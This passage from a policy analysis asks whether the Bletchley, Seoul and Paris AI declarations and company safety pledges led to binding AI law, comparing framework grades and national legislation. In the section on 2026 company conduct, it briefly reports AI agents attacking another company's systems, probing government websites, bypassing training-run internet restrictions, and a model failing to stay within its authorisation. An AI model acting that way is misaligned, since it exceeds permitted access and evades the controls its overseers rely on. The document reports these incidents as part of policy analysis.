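Finke also observes that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in the danger. This weakens the third view, which treats a government's refusal as fixed. If declarations calmed leaders, as the lulling critique predicts, the declarations could have helped make a treaty unavailable. The stated American reasons don't support this, though, because Trump and Kratsios talked about leadership and sovereignty and did not claim that earlier summits had dealt with the danger.

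Willing states could have made a treaty among themselves, as the Council of Europe's treaty shows. Javadi thought that the states with the most advanced AI might stay out of a strict UN treaty, as nuclear-armed states have stayed out of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. He still preferred a binding treaty, with fewer members who could recruit others over time. Its members could not send inspectors to laboratories in California or Beijing without permission, but they could agree on what a company must do before selling to their citizens. The September signatories could have asked for this kind of agreement but did not.

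Every government could pass its own AI law, though how much such a law can affect models outside its territory is disputed. Christoph, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that strict European rules need not change a model, because its developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply more paperwork in Europe. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. Making a different model for each market would cost too much, so a company that has signed the code would probably follow it worldwide. If Iradukunda is right, a large market's rules can influence frontier models without a treaty.

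Most of the governments that Schwab and colleagues studied had made little use of their power to legislate on AI at home. By 30 July 2026, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and the EU was the only jurisdiction in the study that legally required developers to evaluate their models. American opposition to a treaty cannot by itself explain this, because these governments did not need American consent to pass their own laws.

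## Whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

Where no law requires developers to evaluate their models, the public depends largely on companies' promises, of which the Seoul commitments are the most specific. If companies keep these commitments, people get some of the protection a binding rule would give, and a government that delays a law because of them loses less by waiting. If companies break them, people are reassured but not protected, which is the risk described in the lulling critique.

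A company can also publish the framework it promised and then ignore it, or follow it because it requires very little. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework exists and can judge its contents with some effort, but they can see much less of what happens inside the company.

### Who published a safety framework

The signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a safety framework. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, the list included frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has an interest in their success, but that matters little for a simple count.

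METR also recorded what the 12 frameworks contained in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table combines the two sources.

| Signatories | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
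| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |
| IBM, Samsung | Related document only | – | – |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No framework | – | – |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise concluded that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not kept the commitment.

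Even the figure of 12 slightly overstates compliance. The companies had promised frameworks focused on severe risks, but METR noted that Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks emphasise risks specific to particular uses. Cohere's covers problems such as discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real but were not the Seoul summit's main focus.

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks before the summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the Seoul commitments drew on all three. Most of the other companies' frameworks came later. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, and more than half of the announcements dated from 2025.

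No official body monitored compliance, so a watchdog group checked whether companies had met the deadline. On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. Meta and xAI still appear on METR's list of publishers because METR counted documents, whereas The Midas Project compared them with the pledge. The UN's telecommunications agency later cited the watchdog's tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

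In early June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, at least two of the 20 companies still had not published the full framework they had promised. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

Published frameworks also keep changing. The 19 November 2026 copy of METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from that year, compared with four from the previous two and a half years. A company may have good reasons to revise its policy this often, but frequent revisions make it harder for outsiders to tell which promises are in force.

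### Thresholds and the promise to stop

The strongest Seoul promise was that a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below thresholds it had set. In December 2025, only the six companies in the first row of the table had frameworks with thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment.

A framework of this kind is supposed to work as a series of if-then rules. The company decides how much risk it will tolerate, then picks a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability, and a level of protection that must be in place once a model reaches that score. If the company cannot provide that protection, it stops until it can.

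Most thresholds are looser than that. In the passages that METR quotes, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk applies to a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Experts could reasonably disagree about what counts as meaningful. Microsoft deliberately uses qualitative thresholds because it considers the science too immature for stricter ones. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might stay below them if another model already offered the same help.

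Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They worked for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low marks.

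All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development and did not say clearly who would make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues thought could let the whole industry lower its standards. They concluded that the commitments were often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

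The grades assess the companies' documents, not their conduct. A firm with a vague framework might be careful in practice, and the comparison with nuclear power is demanding for an industry that began writing these policies in 2023. But the vagueness still matters, because a government that relies on a pledge needs to be able to tell when a company has broken it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. Its summer 2026 index covered nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew. They judged against a fixed standard and chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

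| Company | Seoul signatory | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | B- |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F | D- |

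Signing the Seoul commitments does not predict these grades well. Alibaba never signed them but scored higher than two companies that did. The index attributes Alibaba's grade largely to Chinese regulation rather than voluntary action by the company. The four companies with the highest grades all signed, but three of them had frameworks before the summit. Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, though a strong effect of signing would probably be visible.

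The index also casts doubt on some of the promises in METR's table. METR listed xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but the index found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. It was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives. OpenAI's leadership could override the company's safety advisory group. The companies had promised at Seoul to assign roles and responsibilities for carrying out their frameworks, and a safety team that executives can overrule meets that promise only weakly.

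The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it is not a neutral party. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said on publication that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Its experts relied mostly on public information, so a company that does careful work in private could get a poor grade. The institute also had to assume that official reports were truthful, and four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. SaferAI supplied the indicators for the safety frameworks grade and much of the evidence behind them, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

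### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out their commitments. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledge. They complained that the company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

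A spokesperson for Google DeepMind told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But outside testing does not show whether the company published the results on time.

The promise of transparency has no deadline, and no body has the authority to interpret it, so whether a late report breaks the pledge depends on how one reads the promise. When an MP asked what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She added that the AI Security Institute was discussing implementation with all the major developers. If a statute had required the report by a set date, a regulator or court could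 have decided whether a late one was a breach.

Still, the pledge allowed the lawmakers to accuse Google of breaking a promise rather than just being careless. This is weak evidence against the idea that pledges make legislators complacent, though lawmakers who sign a PauseAI letter are probably the least likely to become so.

### The White House commitments

The closest measured comparison is an earlier set of American commitments. In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the wording of the commitments to break them down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

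A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each scored 67, IBM 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, and Cohere 43. Adobe, Palantir, Inflection, Stability AI and Scale AI all scored 37. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. The ten companies that also made the Seoul commitments averaged 63 per cent.

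Results differed even more by promise:

- **Marking AI-generated audio and images.** Companies averaged 92 per cent. Half of them made no such models and so had nothing to mark, but the other half still averaged 84.
- **Rewarding outsiders who report flaws.** The average was 34 per cent, and eight companies scored zero.
- **Protecting model weights from theft.** Eleven companies scored zero. The study's abstract gives an average of 17 per cent and its results section 22.9; the scores of the individual companies fit the lower figure.
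- **Sharing information.** All 16 belonged to a forum for this purpose, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

The study measures disclosure more directly than compliance. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some companies with low scores may therefore have kept their commitments. Other scores are probably too high, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also did things that worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents abuse from being detected.

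Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies were willing to sign early rather than the effect of signing.

The companies said they intended to follow the White House commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so the pledge was, at least on paper, a stopgap. President Trump later repealed Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally cancelled the companies' commitments. The voluntary pledge therefore outlasted an order that had legal force. Bunn's arms control cases would suggest the opposite, although an executive order is easier to reverse than a ratified treaty.

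### How companies behaved in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for competition. They do let a company change its approach as the science develops, if it announces and explains the change. Anthropic made its change public, but a rival's progress isn't a scientific finding about whether a model is safe.

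Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. Including Anthropic, four of the six companies whose frameworks had contained the full set of thresholds and halting conditions have now done so. The institute's index did not cover the other two, Microsoft and G42.

If the more careful companies pause and the less careful ones continue, the most capable models may end up in worse hands. This is a serious argument for making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support the option of a slowdown, but only if other leading companies in several countries, including China, stop on the same verifiable terms. If this argument is right, a unilateral pledge to pause was never very reliable. The argument also strengthens the case for binding rules, because a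 rule that covered every competitor would remove the main reason for making a pause depend on them.

OpenAI's conduct is evidence that it kept the commitments. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it limited access to the model's full hacking capabilities. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. Announcing that a model has reached a threshold and then restricting it is roughly how a safety framework should work. But OpenAI itself set the threshold and judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

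Later that month OpenAI went further, after an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models where these involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites.

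OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company that gives up a planned release loses money and attention, so this is better evidence of restraint than any published framework. The Seoul commitments were meant to find dangerous capabilities before they did harm. OpenAI shelved Astra before the public had it, whereas the earlier pauses came only after agents had reached systems outside the company.

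OpenAI took three months to inform Australia of a breach. This probably did not violate the Seoul commitments, because they set no deadline for reporting incidents. Governments therefore could not rely on the commitments for early warning.

Anthropic, too, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It did this about six months after removing its pledge to pause. A company can therefore do more than its written promises require, as well as less.

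### Why a pause does not show that Seoul worked

OpenAI would probably have paused training even without the Seoul commitments. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, and it had customers, investors and possible lawsuits to think about. It also had a safety framework before the Seoul summit, so even if the framework prompted the pauses, the commitments may have added little. A statement from OpenAI that it had paused because of the commitments would be some evidence that they mattered, although companies have reasons to describe a decision forced on them as keeping a promise.

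The retreats do not prove that the pledge was worthless either. Anthropic might have weakened its policy sooner without its public promise to two governments, though the promise may also have made no difference to the timing.

The evidence that the pledge influenced publication is stronger. It set a date, several companies published their first frameworks around that date, and most of them had shown no sign of having one before the Seoul summit. The EU had already adopted its AI Act, and companies may also have been preparing for that, but the Act would not explain why they published in the weeks around the Paris summit. If the pledge did cause this, its influence was still limited, since eight signatories had not published a proper framework ten months after it was made.

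The effect of the pledge will be harder to isolate from now on, because a company that publishes a framework in 2026 and follows it may be doing so to comply with other rules rather than to keep its Seoul promise. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues report that the law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though they found it legally unclear what would count as a violation. The EU's code of practice also requires its signatories to give regulators a framework.

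## What binding AI law signatory governments passed afterwards

California and the EU have turned part of the Seoul pledge into law, but no American state signed a declaration, and the EU had proposed its AI Act two years before the first summit. A list of laws passed since 2023 is therefore weak evidence of whether declarations substitute for binding rules. What a government had planned when it signed also matters, as do the reasons ministers gave for any later delay. Britain is the hardest case, because it started the summits, later promised binding rules, and still has no law on frontier models.

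### Britain's reluctance came before the summit

British ministers had decided against regulating AI models well before Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* quotes a July 2022 policy paper: "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". In a March 2023 white paper, ministers kept that approach and called it "premature" to act on foundation models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The declaration therefore did not cause their reluctance to regulate, though it could have prolonged it.

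In a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak said the public should not rely on developers "marking their own homework". But he also said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He was arguing for research before regulation, and the summit was consistent with that because it launched a scientific report.

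Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, responded to the Bletchley Declaration by calling for binding requirements on the companies building powerful AI. He called the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an "inaction man".

The government also moved slightly towards Kyle's position. In February 2024 it said it expected all countries to want mandatory measures for the most capable systems "in time", but thought its existing approach was enough for now. It had conceded much less in its white paper eleven months earlier. Bletchley may have contributed to the change, but so may the rapid improvement of AI models over the same months.

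### Labour's promise and the missing bill

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a weaker commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned legislation. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but did not commit to a bill in that session of Parliament.

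According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), an opinion piece calling for an AI law, a draft bill was due by the end of 2024, and a consultation was expected in late 2025. Neither had appeared by spring 2026.

The British government had planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit models like the one behind ChatGPT to the AI Security Institute for testing. In June 2025, Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* ("Great Britain delays AI regulation and plans a more comprehensive law") reported that ministers had postponed it to align with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle, by then technology secretary, planned a broader bill for the next session that would also cover copyright, which was the subject of a dispute between the government and musicians such as Elton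 John and Kate Bush.

Kyle had said the companies he was dealing with were "outspending our entire British state" on innovation, and that this called for humility and "statecraft". Starmer wrote in January 2025 that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate".

This is some of the best evidence that declarations did not substitute for binding rules in Britain. Unusually, there was a specific planned rule that a declaration could have displaced, and the reported reasons for postponing it were American policy and investment. Britain's reputation for leading on AI safety might also have made ministers feel safer delaying it, but nothing in these accounts suggests that this was the deciding reason.

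### Voluntary testing as a reason to wait

British ministers have come closer to treating voluntary testing as a substitute for law. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that the government would consider regulation if its current arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Under those arrangements, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google voluntarily give the AI Security Institute early access to their models. If ministers will legislate only when the voluntary scheme fails, they have a reason to wait as long as it seems to work.

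Critics of declarations have not had a statement like this from a minister before. But it concerns testing agreements, which are only loosely linked to the summits. By the time governments and companies endorsed joint testing at Bletchley, Britain had already created and funded the body that does it.

The scheme also depended on the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing the newest models, and that the British institute had only recently resumed its work when Narayan spoke on 12 October. A British statute could have made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Such a statute could not have overruled an American ban, but it would have given developers a commercial reason to lobby against one.

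On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator with power to enforce it. The cross-party committee of MPs and peers found that British law mostly applies when someone uses an AI system, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before release or stop its release, and the AI Security Institute has no statutory power. Under the committee's proposal, a statutory body could test systems before release and withdraw risky ones (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, *AI & Human Rights*).

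In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the press release for its report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights also said that Britain should keep a leading role at AI summits and seek to join international declarations. Its members evidently did not think that declarations had kept Britain from passing an AI law, or at least did not think that leaving them would help.

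Some regulators had told the committee that they lacked money more than legal powers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair described as equivalent to a 35 per cent cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) reports that the privacy regulator did not consider the challenges AI poses to data protection "insurmountable under the current legislation". These points are reasonable for discrimination and privacy but have little bearing on frontier models, which neither regulator has the power to approve or refuse.

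The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, introduced his own stricter bill that month. Drafted by ControlAI, it would ban the development of artificial superintelligence. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any AI system able to seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the authorities (quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Parliament was due to debate the bill on 13 November, but bills without government backing rarely become law (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

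Narayan said in October that "we will legislate wherever necessary". He proposed amending a cyber security bill before Parliament to help identify serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the proposal included no new regulatory power, no timetable and "no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

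At the end of November Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human control. His main proposal was a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on AI safety that Britain would pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with independent testing. His plans, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, included passing the cyber security bill but no bill on frontier AI.

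Critics can fairly say that this looks like Bletchley again. Burnham, the British prime minister, thinks the danger is urgent, but he has offered an international compact and voluntary testing more than two years after his party promised a law. However, the compact may turn out to be binding, and Burnham inherited the delay from a government that had cited investment as the reason for it.

An August 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions by Schwab and colleagues counts 12 binding provisions on general-purpose AI in Britain, more than in any other jurisdiction studied except the EU and Brazil. All 12 are in the Online Safety Act 2023, which became law the week before the Bletchley summit, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. None of them imposes a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

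### The European Union was already legislating

In 2018, 25 European governments signed a non-binding declaration of cooperation on AI, and the next year an expert group appointed by the European Commission published non-binding ethics guidelines. The Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2021. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) presents the act as a response to the limits of non-binding texts, which shaped expectations but imposed no legal duties.

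If that account is right, the EU is an example of soft law leading to hard law. But the hard law coming second doesn't prove that the soft law caused it, and the EU is unusual. It has a parliament, a court and an established way of making laws that bind companies directly, while the governments at Bletchley had no shared institution that could turn their declaration into a binding rule.

The summit took place during the negotiations on the EU AI Act that matter most for frontier AI. The European Parliament had added general-purpose AI to the draft in June 2023, and negotiators then created the stricter category for models with "systemic risk". About two weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that foundation models be governed by codes of conduct instead of binding obligations. Negotiators nevertheless agreed on binding obligations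 that December.

This episode partly supports both sides. Three signatories tried to weaken a binding rule soon after signing, as critics of declarations would expect, although France and Germany also had their own AI companies to protect. The rule survived, so signing had not led the other negotiators to stop pressing for it.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them for weaknesses, including by simulating attacks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains in detail how to comply. Companies may use the code to show that they comply, but it binds only those that sign it. The EU has since removed the Commission's power to extend the code to everyone, reasoning that such codes "have limited legal effect". The act, which is the strictest AI law in the study by Schwab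 and colleagues, therefore leaves much of its detail to a voluntary document.

In August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, including through fines. That same summer, the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The postponement shows why a declaration's effect could be hard to detect, because a government can delay or weaken a law after passing it without changing the total number of laws.

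### South Korea, the United States and China

South Korea comes closest to the pattern defenders of declarations hope for, but its plan for an AI law predates the summits. A parliamentary subcommittee approved an earlier bill in February 2023. South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024, and its National Assembly passed a general AI law that December. The law and its implementing decree took effect in January 2026.

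The Korean law requires AI businesses to assess and manage risks. Its strictest duties apply only to state-of-the-art models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and that meet a test of severity. A model between the two thresholds can therefore face extra duties in the EU but no equivalent ones in Korea. The law has no channel for reporting serious AI incidents, although Korean officials were consulting on rules for high-performance AI that might partly fill the gap.

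The United States introduced binding federal rules two days before Bletchley, when Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most advanced models to tell the government about training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Since then, the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements for frontier models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence and pausing AI development until the country has safety regulations.

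American states have gone further. California's governor vetoed a strict bill on frontier models in 2024, then signed the milder SB 53 in September 2025. SB 53 defines frontier models as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it requires the largest developers of these models to publish safety frameworks. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

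In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators noted that major developers already published safety frameworks as a matter of good practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. A voluntary practice that the Seoul commitments had helped to spread became an argument for a law. This is probably the clearest American example of voluntary commitments leading to binding rules, though the practice was older than Seoul and a company pledge is not a declaration by governments.

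China had binding rules before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. Its measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and it has since required companies to label AI-generated content. These rules mainly cover what AI services show the public, not the frontier risks that the declaration focused on. The Chinese government also put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, before the summit, but dropped it from the 2025 plan. It had less need than Sunak or Starmer to satisfy an opposition party by pointing to a declaration, so governments can postpone AI laws for other reasons.

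### Twenty jurisdictions compared

The study by Schwab and colleagues allows a wider comparison, although it leaves out the United States and China. They searched official texts published by 30 July 2026 and asked whether each one dealt specifically with general-purpose AI. A text could qualify in two ways:

- It defined general-purpose AI, or a recognised type of it such as generative AI, as what it governed.
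- Its provisions responded to risks specific to such systems. Provisions on loss of human control, or on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, always counted.

General AI laws did not qualify merely because they could apply to a chatbot, which excluded the Council of Europe treaty. Defence and companies' voluntary commitments were also left out. A law against deepfakes could count if it explicitly covered AI-generated material, so the test restricted a law's subject more tightly than what the law did.

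The researchers found 101 relevant texts with 382 provisions, of which 85 were binding and in force. The EU had 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea eight. The counts reflect how much each jurisdiction has written, not how demanding its rules are, because the researchers usually recorded one provision for each section of a text.

They report that ten jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own. The table shows their results alongside the official list of Bletchley signatories. It includes the United Arab Emirates among the ten because the country's only binding rules apply within Dubai.

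| | Signed the Bletchley Declaration | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Binding provision on general-purpose AI | Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, EU, India, Singapore, South Korea | Peru, Taiwan |
| None of its own | Chile, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates | South Africa |

Eight of the 17 signatories had binding provisions, compared with two of the three non-signatories. Counting France and Germany, where the EU's law applies directly, raises the signatory total to ten. With only three non-signatories, we can conclude almost nothing from the difference. Taiwan is also routinely left out of international meetings, so we can't infer from its absence from Bletchley whether it wanted to sign.

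The table is more useful for checking sweeping claims. Among the signatories, the EU has detailed duties for developers, Britain has rules on content and crime, and others have no binding provisions at all. Anyone who thinks that declarations reliably replace law, or reliably lead to it, has to explain this variation.

Very few of the binding rules apply to the companies that build models. According to the study's summary, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but according to a later chapter, a clause of the Korean law does too. Either way, at least 15 of the 17 signatories had not enacted such a requirement themselves.

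Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, all signatories, have bills that would require developers or users of AI systems to evaluate those systems, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. Brazil's bill had been before its legislature for more than three years by then, so it predates the Bletchley Declaration.

Governments can also compel companies without a statute. Japan has no binding provision on general-purpose AI, but an expert told the researchers that Japanese companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Banks in the United Arab Emirates likewise risk their licences if they ignore the central bank's guidance. If declarations lead to such guidance, counting only binding laws will miss part of their effect.

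### How far laws reuse the declarations' words

Defenders of declarations predict that governments will use the agreed terms in their laws. The best example is Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act. The Bletchley governments had warned of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The recital repeats that phrase word for word in its account of systemic risk and attributes it to "international approaches".

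Two groups of drafters probably didn't come up with such an awkward phrase independently. EU negotiators were finishing the act when the Bletchley text appeared, and they evidently used it, so a declaration supplied language for a binding law within months.

But a recital only explains a law and guides its interpretation, and does not itself impose duties. The AI Act's duties rest on a category that EU negotiators developed for their own purposes. The recital also lists weapons and cyber risks in terms close to those of a code of conduct that the G7 issued two days before the Bletchley summit, so the summit was one of several sources. The AI Act's rules would probably have been the same without the summit, though the recital would have been worded slightly differently.

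South Korea's government co-hosted the summit where ministers singled out the risks of AI helping with weapons and evading human oversight. But Schwab and colleagues found that the Korean law names no catastrophic risk of this kind, and refers instead to risks such as those to critical infrastructure, public health and fundamental rights.

Signatories that do address loss of control describe it in quite different ways:

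- Ethics guidance in the United Arab Emirates says that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people.
- The Australian state of New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches.
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions.
- The EU's code of practice tells companies when not to proceed with a model.

No two of these rules share a threshold or trigger. The UAE, Australia, India and the EU all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which described problems of control as a serious risk, but that agreement did not lead them to a common rule.

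Across the twenty jurisdictions, governments named 16 methods of evaluating or checking AI, from safety tests to audits, but seldom said what result would count as a failure. Only two texts, the EU's code and a British account of how the AI Security Institute works, call for tests of how much a model adds to what its user could already do. Such tests would provide roughly the information needed to assess the weapons risk that the Seoul ministers described. Of 127 prohibitions, one covered help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covered offensive cyber capabilities, though the Bletchley governments had singled out both biotechnology and cybersecurity.

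"Frontier" is more widely used as a general term than as a legal category. California uses it in statute, but researchers and companies were already using it in 2023, before the summit made it famous. California's harm categories, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", have no direct counterpart in the EU's law, so a company operating in both places has to work with two sets of terms.

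### What happened after Britain and the United States refused to sign

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, which offers a rough test of the critics' case. If declarations relieve the pressure to legislate, a government that refuses to sign one should have less to cite as evidence of action and might legislate more.

After the Paris statement, neither Britain nor the United States moved towards binding rules on frontier models. Within four months, Britain had reportedly postponed its narrow testing bill. Trump had already revoked Biden's order and did not replace it with a binding equivalent. In May 2025 he signed a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but this had little to do with the Paris statement. In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in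 court.

The laws that California and New York passed in the same period are weak evidence for the critics, even though they were new binding rules in a country that had refused to sign. Neither state had signed the earlier texts, and California legislators had been working on frontier AI since before the Paris summit. The lack of federal rules gave them a much more obvious reason to act.

After endorsing the Paris statement, the EU began applying its duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025, but it later postponed those for high-risk systems. Both steps had reasons unrelated to Paris. The duties for general-purpose models were already planned, and the postponement followed complaints from companies about the cost of complying.

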